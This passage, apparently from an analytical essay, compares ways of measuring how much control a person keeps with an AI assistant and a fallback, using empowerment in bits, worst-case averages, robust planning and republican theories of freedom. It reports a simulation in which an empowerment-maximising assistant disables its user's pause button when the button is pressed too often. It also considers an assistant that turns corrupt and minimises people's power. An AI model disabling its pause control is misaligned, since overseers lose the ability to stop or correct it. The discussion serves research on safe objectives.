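The result for B depends heavily on which goals are included in the average. Suppose that under each goal, every outcome has its own random value between 0 and 1, and a failure has value 0. The best of *n* such outcomes has an average value of *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 0.999 for A's 1,024 outcomes and 0.889 for B's eight. Adding B then raises the hourly average from 0.9890 to 0.9975. Giving A 21 more outcomes would raise it by 0.00002, and even an unlimited number would add less than 0.001, so by this measure no increase in A's range could make up for losing B.

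Now suppose each goal is to reach one specific outcome out of the 1,024. B can help with only eight of these goals, so it adds almost nothing.

| Average | A alone | A and B | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars an hour | 99.00 | 99.57 | 0.58% |
| Empowerment in bits, if the person sees whether A works | 9.9000 | 9.9285 | 0.29% |
| Value attained, if every outcome has some random worth | 0.9890 | 0.9975 | 0.85% |
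| Value attained, if only one outcome will do | 0.99000 | 0.99007 | 0.0075% |

Which set of goals is more realistic depends on the person. The third row is closer to the truth for someone who is mostly happy with any of several useful things to do during an outage, and the last row is closer for someone who needs one specific document. Measuring in dollars avoids this choice only because the running example sets the value of an hour with B at $60.

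Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a goal-based measure specifically for people. If *C*(*g*) is the probability that a person would attain goal *g* if they pursued it, discounted for delay, the person's power is

log₂ Σ *C*(*g*)^ζ,

where the sum runs over all possible goals. They suggest setting ζ to 2, which favours reliability. As Heitzig and Potham (2025) explained in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, a choice between two certain outcomes should count for more than a choice between two coin tosses.

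A power formula that favors reliability can still give B almost no value if it is calculated before it is clear whether A will work. With the 1,024 outcomes as the goals and no discounting, B raises the probability of attaining eight goals from 0.99 to 0.9995 and leaves the other 1,016 unchanged. The person's power rises by 0.0002 bits, less than a hundredth of B's value under empowerment. The formula adds up the goals before taking the logarithm, so a large improvement in a rare situation becomes a tiny improvement in a few goals. Calculated during an outage, the same formula gives B about 2.85 bits. Heitzig and Potham apply the formula separately to each moment and combine the moments in a way that gives extra weight to the bad ones.

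Their analysis also gives a different reason to want a fallback, because in their model a person with a good one is more likely to keep the ability to pause an assistant. The assistant maximises people's power and can decide whether its user has a working pause button. It tends to leave the button working unless the user presses it too often or would lose too much power while the assistant is paused. In one simulation, the user has 100 bits of power with the assistant and 90 without it, and the assistant disables the button if the chance of a press at each step exceeds about one in eleven. By their approximate formula, a fallback that halved the gap to 5 bits would roughly double that threshold.

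### Are a correct model and a long horizon enough?

A defender of empowerment could say that these are faults of particular estimates, not of the measure. If the assistant had a correct model of the world that included outages and closed accounts, and looked far enough ahead, losing B would lower the person's empowerment, as it should.

Myers and colleagues provide some theoretical support for looking far ahead by proving that, with a long enough horizon, effective empowerment sets a minimum for the average reward a person obtains. The proof assumes that people's goals are spread evenly over all states and that a person could eventually reach any state. The second assumption fits an outage better than a permanent withdrawal. The minimum also doesn't show how much a person loses when B disappears, because their average reward could drop from well above the minimum to just above it.

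The model must include what the person finds out, and when, as well as represent failures correctly. When the person had to choose before knowing whether A worked, the calculation used the right failure rates for both channels and still gave B no value.

The effect of a longer horizon depends on the kind of loss. Suppose empowerment depends only on what the person has brought about by the end of the day, and each outage lasts 78 minutes. A works for most of the day, so the person can reach any of the 1,024 outcomes by waiting or starting early. Empowerment is therefore 10 bits with or without B. Over this horizon, the measure doesn't reflect the outage, which is reasonable if the work can wait but misleading if it was due at noon.

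Counting every hour avoids this problem. Over a year, B then adds about 250 bits to a total of roughly 87,000. But its share is still 0.29%, and the 21 extra outcomes gain just as much from the longer count.

For withdrawals, the defender is largely right. Suppose A's provider has a 2% chance of withdrawing A each year and the person never finds a replacement. Averaged over ten years, A would be gone about 9% of the time, and B would be worth about 0.3 bits, ten times as much as before. Making up for the loss of B would take about 260 extra outcomes, up from 21.

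An assistant has to look far ahead to take the chance of a withdrawal into account. Many training methods use a discount factor γ, which makes each step count a little less than the one before, so the assistant looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. If a step is an hour and γ is 0.99, the assistant looks about 100 hours ahead, and the chance of a withdrawal in that time is about 0.02%. To look a year ahead, it would need a γ of about 0.9999.

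The 2% is also invented, but Heitzig and Potham suggest a method that doesn't need a realistic figure. The assistant would plan as though it might become defunct, at a rate higher than 1 − γ. It would then always expect to fail within its planning horizon, which should discourage it from making people too dependent on it. With γ at 0.99, the assumed rate would be more than 1% an hour, deliberately set far above any realistic risk of withdrawal to protect the user.

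They also warn that training could produce world models that are convenient but inaccurate, leading to "wishful thinking". A model in which the assistant never fails would be convenient in this sense, because it would make every plan that relies on the assistant look better than it is.

When outages are the only risk, exchanging B for 21 new outcomes still raises average empowerment, even if the assistant's model is correct and includes feedback and a horizon of any length. The person becomes slightly more empowered in 99 hours out of 100 but loses all control in nearly every hour when A is down. Someone who dreads having no working channel would consider the exchange a loss, and better forecasts by the assistant would not resolve that disagreement.

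## Measures that give more weight to rare losses of control

Someone who dreads having no working channel can object that average empowerment gives too little weight to rare losses of control. A developer could still measure control in bits but combine the good and bad hours differently. Two arrangements, the pair and the upgrade, show how much this matters. In both, A works 99% of the time and the person can see whether it is working. The pair has B as a fallback. The upgrade has no fallback, but its improved A reaches about 1,097 outcomes, or 10.1 bits.

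The pair provides 10 bits when A works and 2.85 bits when it doesn't, for an average of 9.93. The upgrade provides 10.1 bits or nothing, for an average of 10.00. An assistant that maximised the average would choose the upgrade, even though the upgrade leaves the person with no channel for 87.6 hours a year instead of 4.4.

### Scoring the bad cases

The simplest alternative is to remove each channel in turn and record the least control that remains. In the pair, losing B leaves 10 bits and losing A leaves 3 bits if B works. The pair therefore scores 3, and the upgrade scores zero. Like Ford's ranking of supplier sites, this method needs no estimate of how often anything fails.

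That is also its weakness, because the score is the same whether A fails every day or once a century, and it doesn't include what A can do while it works. Someone who used only this score would give up most of what A can do to make B slightly better.

Conditional value at risk uses probabilities but looks only at the worst cases. It is the average result over a chosen share of them, such as the worst 5%. If A is down for a share *u* of the time, and the person has *L* bits during an outage and *H* bits otherwise, then for any share α of at least *u* it equals

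[*uL* + (α − *u*)*H*]/α.

One-fifth of the worst 5% of hours are outages, and the rest are ordinary hours. The pair therefore scores (2.85 + 4 × 10)/5 = 8.57 bits, and the upgrade scores (0 + 4 × 10.1)/5 = 8.08 bits. Over the worst 1%, the pair scores 2.85 bits and the upgrade scores zero. The upgrade scores higher only if α is above about 29%, so the exact value of α matters little to anyone mainly worried about bad hours.

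A similar-sounding measure gives the opposite answer. Cadenas and colleagues judged banks by the loss that each had only a small probability of exceeding. The equivalent here is the level of control the person has at least 95% of the time, which is 10 bits with the pair and 10.1 bits with the upgrade. Outages take up only 1% of the time, so they don't affect this figure, however little control they leave.

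The result also depends on the length of each case. If each case is a whole year and every year has 67 short outages, all years look alike and the upgrade scores higher again. A withdrawal that removes A for three months would still stand out. If A's ordinary outages are ignored, such a year averages 8.2 bits with the pair and 7.6 with the upgrade. Years are therefore short enough for someone worried about losing an account, but hours are better if the concern is missing a deadline.

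### Making the last bits count most

Another approach keeps every hour in the average but first applies a concave transform, a function that rises more and more slowly. Going from zero to 3 bits then adds more to the score than going from 7 to 10. The square root is a mild example. A much stronger one is

*f*(*x*) = −2^(−*x*),

which halves the remaining penalty with each extra bit.

The next table converts the transformed averages back into bits by finding the constant level of control that would give the same score. The last column shows how many outcomes the original A would have to gain to make up for losing B.

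| Measure | Pair | Upgrade | Extra outcomes that make up for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 9.93 | 10.00 | 21 |
| Average of square roots | 9.91 | 9.90 | 80 |
| Average of the worst 5% | 8.57 | 8.08 | 654 |
| Average of −2^(−*x*) | 8.73 | 6.52 | No number is enough |
| Average of the worst 1% | 2.85 | 0 | No number is enough |
| Control left after the worst single failure | 3 | 0 | No number is enough |

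Even the square root reverses the ranking, but only narrowly. With the stronger transform, an A that could do infinitely many things but had no fallback would score only 6.64 bits, because its outages alone would limit the score to that. This limit depends on how often A fails. If A were down for less than about ten hours a year, a large enough improvement to A could make up for losing B.

Under the stronger transform, a dull tool with 128 outcomes that never failed would score 7 bits and rank above the infinitely capable assistant that is down 1% of the time. Most people would probably prefer the assistant despite the outages. A developer who uses such a transform therefore has to choose its strength carefully, and the mathematics doesn't determine how cautious a person should be.

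### What Heitzig and Potham's measure does about risk

Heitzig and Potham's 2025 measure of human power includes a strong transform of this kind. They introduced it mainly to discourage inequality, and its effect on rare outages is largely a by-product.

Uncertainty enters their calculation in two places. Within a single situation, the exponent ζ favours reliable routes to a goal, as in the formula given earlier, and the result is a person's power in bits, *W*. For one person, the reward that the assistant receives at each moment is

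−2^(−ξη*W*).

The parameter ξ sets how strongly the measure penalizes inequality between people, and η does the same for inequality between moments. When ξ is 1, an assistant cannot justify taking away one person's last choice between two options by giving any number of more such choices to someone who already has one.

The 2025 version takes the expected value across uncertain events. This step is risk-neutral, but the quantity being averaged is already concave, so moments with little power dominate the result. The paper's simulation sets ξ to 1 and η to 1.1. With these settings, the average penalty is about 0.0016 for the pair and 0.0104 for the upgrade, and the 1% of hours when A is down account for 96% of the upgrade's penalty. An assistant with this objective would keep B, provided its model of the world included A's outages.

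In the simulation, a robot on a small grid learned in all five runs to fetch a key, unlock a door and step aside so that a simulated person could pass. This shows that the objective can lead a robot to open up new options, but the simulation didn't test whether the robot would protect a reserve.

In 2026, Heitzig and Potham added a separate parameter, ρ, for aversion to uncertainty about the whole future. For one person, long-term power becomes

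*L* = −log₂ 𝔼[(Σ γ^*t* 2^(−ξη*I*ₜ))^ρ],

where *I*ₜ is the person's power at time *t*, γ discounts later moments, and the expected value runs over possible futures. If ρ is 1, only the expected total of the penalties matters. If it is larger, a small chance of a very bad future is worse than a certainty of a mildly bad one.

This distinguishes withdrawals from outages. The earlier withdrawal, a 2% chance of losing A for 2,190 hours, means an average loss of 43.8 hours. If each hour without a channel carries a penalty of 1, and we ignore discounting and all other hours, then with ρ at 1 this risk is exactly as bad as a certain loss of 43.8 hours. With ρ at 2, the quantity inside the logarithm is 50 times as large for the withdrawal as for the certain loss, so long-term power is 5.6 bits lower.

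Heitzig and Potham derive most of their formula from axioms, but the axioms for this step allow an assistant to be averse to, indifferent to or attracted to uncertainty. They chose aversion because they want the assistant to reduce uncertainty. This choice has a practical drawback, since only with ρ = 1 can a program compute long-term power one step at a time from the power of the states that follow.

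### When nobody knows the probabilities

All these calculations except the single-failure score use the 1% figure for A's downtime. Engineers and economists often plan with a Markov decision process, a model in which each action leads from one state to others with known probabilities. Nilim and El Ghaoui warn in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* that the best plan can be very sensitive to these probabilities, and that estimates of them are often far from accurate.

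A robust Markov decision process replaces each probability with a set of plausible ones and looks for the plan with the best worst case. The value of state *s* becomes

*V*(*s*) = max min [*r*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ *p*(*s*′)*V*(*s*′)],

where *r* is the immediate reward, the sum runs over possible next states *s*′, the maximum is over the person's actions *a*, and the minimum is over the plausible probabilities *p* for that state and action. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, proved that the standard methods for solving such problems carry over if the sets have a property called rectangularity. Roughly, this means that the worst case for one state and action places no limit on the worst case for another.

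Suppose the person knows only that A's downtime is at most 5%. In the worst case, the pair averages 9.64 bits and the upgrade 9.60, so the pair is slightly better. If the limit is 3%, the upgrade is slightly better, and the two are equal at a limit of about 3.4%.

Caution about probabilities doesn't always favour a fallback, because B's readiness is uncertain too. If B might work in only half of A's outages, the pair's worst case at 5% downtime falls to 9.58 bits, and the upgrade does better. A cautious planner who doubts B as much as A may conclude that neither arrangement is clearly better. Testing B would then be more useful than estimating A's downtime again.

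The result depends on where the limits come from. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010) derives them from past observations, using a region that contains the true probabilities with a chosen level of confidence. For someone who has had an account for three years without a closure, a 95% region for the rate of closures runs from zero to about one a year. If replacing A takes three months, the worst rate in that region leaves the person without A for a fifth of the time. If we ignore A's ordinary outages, the pair then provides 8.57 bits and the upgrade provides 8.08.

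Those scores match the ones for the worst 5% of hours because restricting attention to those hours raises the share of outages from 1% to 20%. Conditional value at risk can therefore describe either a person who cares most about bad hours or a person who suspects that bad hours are up to 20 times as common as recorded.

One closure a year is far too pessimistic for most subscribers, and someone with only one year of history would have to allow for three a year. Data from other customers would narrow the range, but few providers publish how many accounts they close. Until they do, a robust calculation is more useful for finding the closure rate at which the decision changes than for making the decision.

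### Four hard cases

Suppose first that A and B run in the same cloud region. A test that removes one channel at a time still gives the pair a score of 3 bits, although a failure of the region would leave 0 bits. The test has to remove shared parts as well as channels, which requires knowing the whole dependency chain. The measures that use probabilities require the probability that A and B fail together. The shared cause considered earlier stops both channels 0.1% of the time. With that cause included, B is down in 14% of A's outages, and the pair's score over the worst 1% of hours falls from 2.85 to 2.57 bits.

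The second case is a useless third channel, such as a novelty program, C, that never fails and offers 100 decorative borders for blank pages. If the person replaced B with C, control after the loss of A would rise from 3 to 6.64 bits. The plain average would rise by only 0.04 bits, but the score over the worst 1% would rise by 3.8 bits. Giving more weight to bad hours therefore makes the mistake of counting outcomes that nobody wants worse. Measuring the fallback in dollars avoids this mistake, since an hour with C is worth nothing.

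Heitzig and Potham count goals instead of states, but their measure has the same difficulty if each border counts as a possible goal. They acknowledge that a set of goals can distort the result when it divides some goals into many more variations than others. However, their measure can also penalise clutter, because they model people as sometimes choosing the wrong option. If choosing correctly among *k* options has probability

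*e*^β/(*e*^β + *k* − 1),

then with ζ at 2, the best number of options is about *e*^β − 1. For β = 3, which describes a rather error-prone user, that is 19. Adding C's 100 borders to B's eight outcomes would then lower this user's power during an outage from 2.1 to 1.4 bits, even with the borders counted as goals. The same formula implies that this user has more power with B's eight options than with A's 1,024, which seems wrong for an assistant that understands plain requests. The penalty makes sense for a cluttered menu, but it is a poor guide to the value of a flexible tool.

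In the third case, A's provider withdraws the service when the person most needs it. Suppose 1% of hours are worth $1,000 each because of deadlines, and the rest are worth $100 each. If A's outages come at random, the person without B loses an average of $1.09 an hour. If they all fall in the deadline hours, the average loss is $10 an hour. Every score in bits is the same in both situations, because A is still available 99% of the time. A measure has to include what is at stake in each hour to distinguish random outages from ones the provider times to put pressure on the customer.

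Robust planning suits this case if its rewards reflect the stakes. Rectangularity lets the highest plausible outage rate apply in the hours when an outage does the most damage, even if the rate is lower at other times. That assumption is too pessimistic for a random network fault but about right for a provider that can choose when an outage happens.

Heitzig and Potham suggest that, to guard against an assistant turning against its user, developers could make it plan as though it had a small chance of becoming permanently corrupt and then trying to minimise people's power. Such an assistant would have a reason to leave people with fallbacks that it could not later disable. Developers would have to add both this assumption and the milder one, that the assistant might stop working, to its model of the world, because neither follows from the objective itself.

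In the last case, the price of A rises from $10 to $40 an hour. A is still on sale, so its availability stays at 99% and none of the scores in bits change. But someone with $400 a week to spend can now afford ten hours instead of 40. If this person works 40 hours a week and B is free, then, ignoring outages, their average falls from 10 bits to about 4.8 with the pair and from 10.1 to 2.5 with the upgrade. Counting what a person can afford to do, rather than what a provider offers, would fix this. A cruder test would treat any price above the person's limit as a failure of A.

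### Is a low probability of interference enough?

A careful enough model can, in principle, handle all four cases. Some political philosophers would still object that it leaves out what is wrong with depending on someone else's goodwill. This objection was originally about laws and rulers, but it applies to anyone who can cut off another person's main channel of control.

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer defend a negative view of freedom, on which a person is free to do something if nobody prevents it. Moen (2023) explains in *Republican Freedom and Liberal Neutrality* that each particular freedom is either present or absent on this view, but overall freedom comes in degrees. It depends on which combinations of actions a person can perform and how likely others are to prevent them.

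Philip Pettit and Quentin Skinner defend the republican view that a person is unfree while someone else has the power to interfere with them at will. Their standard example is a slave whose kind master may never interfere, but who still acts only with the master's permission. *Anarchism and non-domination* quotes Skinner's description of freedom as the power to act according to one's own will, without having to depend on the will of another.

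Pettit objects that if a servant makes interference less likely by flattering the master, a view of freedom based on probability seems to imply that grovelling has made the servant freer. Kramer replies with the example of a bully who stops a boy called Ernest from eating an apple, but lets him have it later, after Ernest flatters him. Ernest could always have obtained the apple by flattery, so flattering the bully gives him no new freedom. He is less free overall because he still cannot eat the apple without flattering the bully.

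The argument about combinations resembles a calculation of empowerment over several steps. Suppose a user can choose whether to keep using A and whether to criticise its provider in public. That makes four combinations, or 2 bits. If the provider closes the accounts of its critics, three combinations remain, or 1.58 bits. If everyone stays quiet and the provider therefore never closes an account, the user still loses some control, but the loss would not appear in an availability record.

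This reply works well when the powerful person would punish something, but less well when interference is unlikely whatever the other person does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003, revised by its editors in June 2026) gives the republican example of a generous husband in a society that lets husbands control their wives. He is extremely unlikely to restrict his wife, but republicans consider her dominated because he could. Others may also treat her differently because they know of his power, for instance when she looks for work.

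Critics answer that if freedom required interference to be impossible, nobody would be free, since a stranger might always attack a passer-by. Pettit and Skinner therefore require only that nobody be able to interfere with impunity. But courts don't punish every attacker, it is unclear how many they would have to punish, and setting a percentage would make freedom depend on probability again.

Sean Ingham and Frank Lovett have tried to avoid making freedom depend on the probability of interference by asking whether people can ignore the possibility of it. In a society where everyone expects husbands to leave their wives alone, learning that one husband is benevolent changes nobody's behaviour, so his wife counts as free. Where husbands commonly dominate, the same news might change behaviour, for example by leading an employer to offer her a job, so she does not count as free. The encyclopedia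 reports the objection that people can ignore a threat only when it is improbable enough, which would make the test depend on probability after all, and describes the dispute as unresolved.

The two sides disagree less about what to do. Carter (2008), in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, says he and Kramer had criticised the republican account of what freedom means, not republican policies. Moen argues that reliably enforced rights serve both ideals, because they make interference less probable and let people look one another in the eye without fear. Laborde (2024), in *Being Free, Feeling Free*, gives judgements about risk a role within republican theory.

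The measures disagree about the pair and the upgrade when A almost never fails. Suppose A's only risk is that the provider closes the account, and that this leaves the person without A just 0.01% of the time. The upgrade then wins even over the worst 1% of hours, by 10.00 bits to 9.93, but the single-failure score still favors the pair, 3 to zero. The single-failure score is closer to the republican view because it measures what would be left if the provider closed the account, however unlikely that is.

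A measure that gives more weight to rare losses of control is still not a measure of domination, because it treats a flood at a data centre the same as a decision to close an account. Republican political theorists object only to the second. An AI model on a person's own laptop may break down more often than a subscription service, but no provider can take it away. A measure of domination would have to record who can cause each failure and what they would lose by doing so.

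Heitzig and Potham included part of this idea in their 2025 model. They assume that people plan for the worst action an assistant has not ruled out by a binding commitment, however well the assistant intends to behave. In their example, a person wants one of two tasks done and can press either of two buttons. If the assistant commits itself to what each button does, a fully rational person has 1 bit of power. If it makes no commitment but privately plans to respond to the buttons, the person can only guess, and with ζ at 2 the measure gives −1 bit. But they calculate the final score from the assistant's actual behaviour, so an unused power to interfere does not count as a loss in itself.

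By the republican standard, a fallback gives only partial independence. If A's provider closes the account, the person can still bring about the eight outcomes available through B, but the other 1,016 remain at the provider's discretion. B's provider has similar discretion over B, and the two companies could in theory act together. A contract that required notice, reasons and a right of appeal would protect all 1,024 outcomes against an arbitrary closure, but not against an outage.
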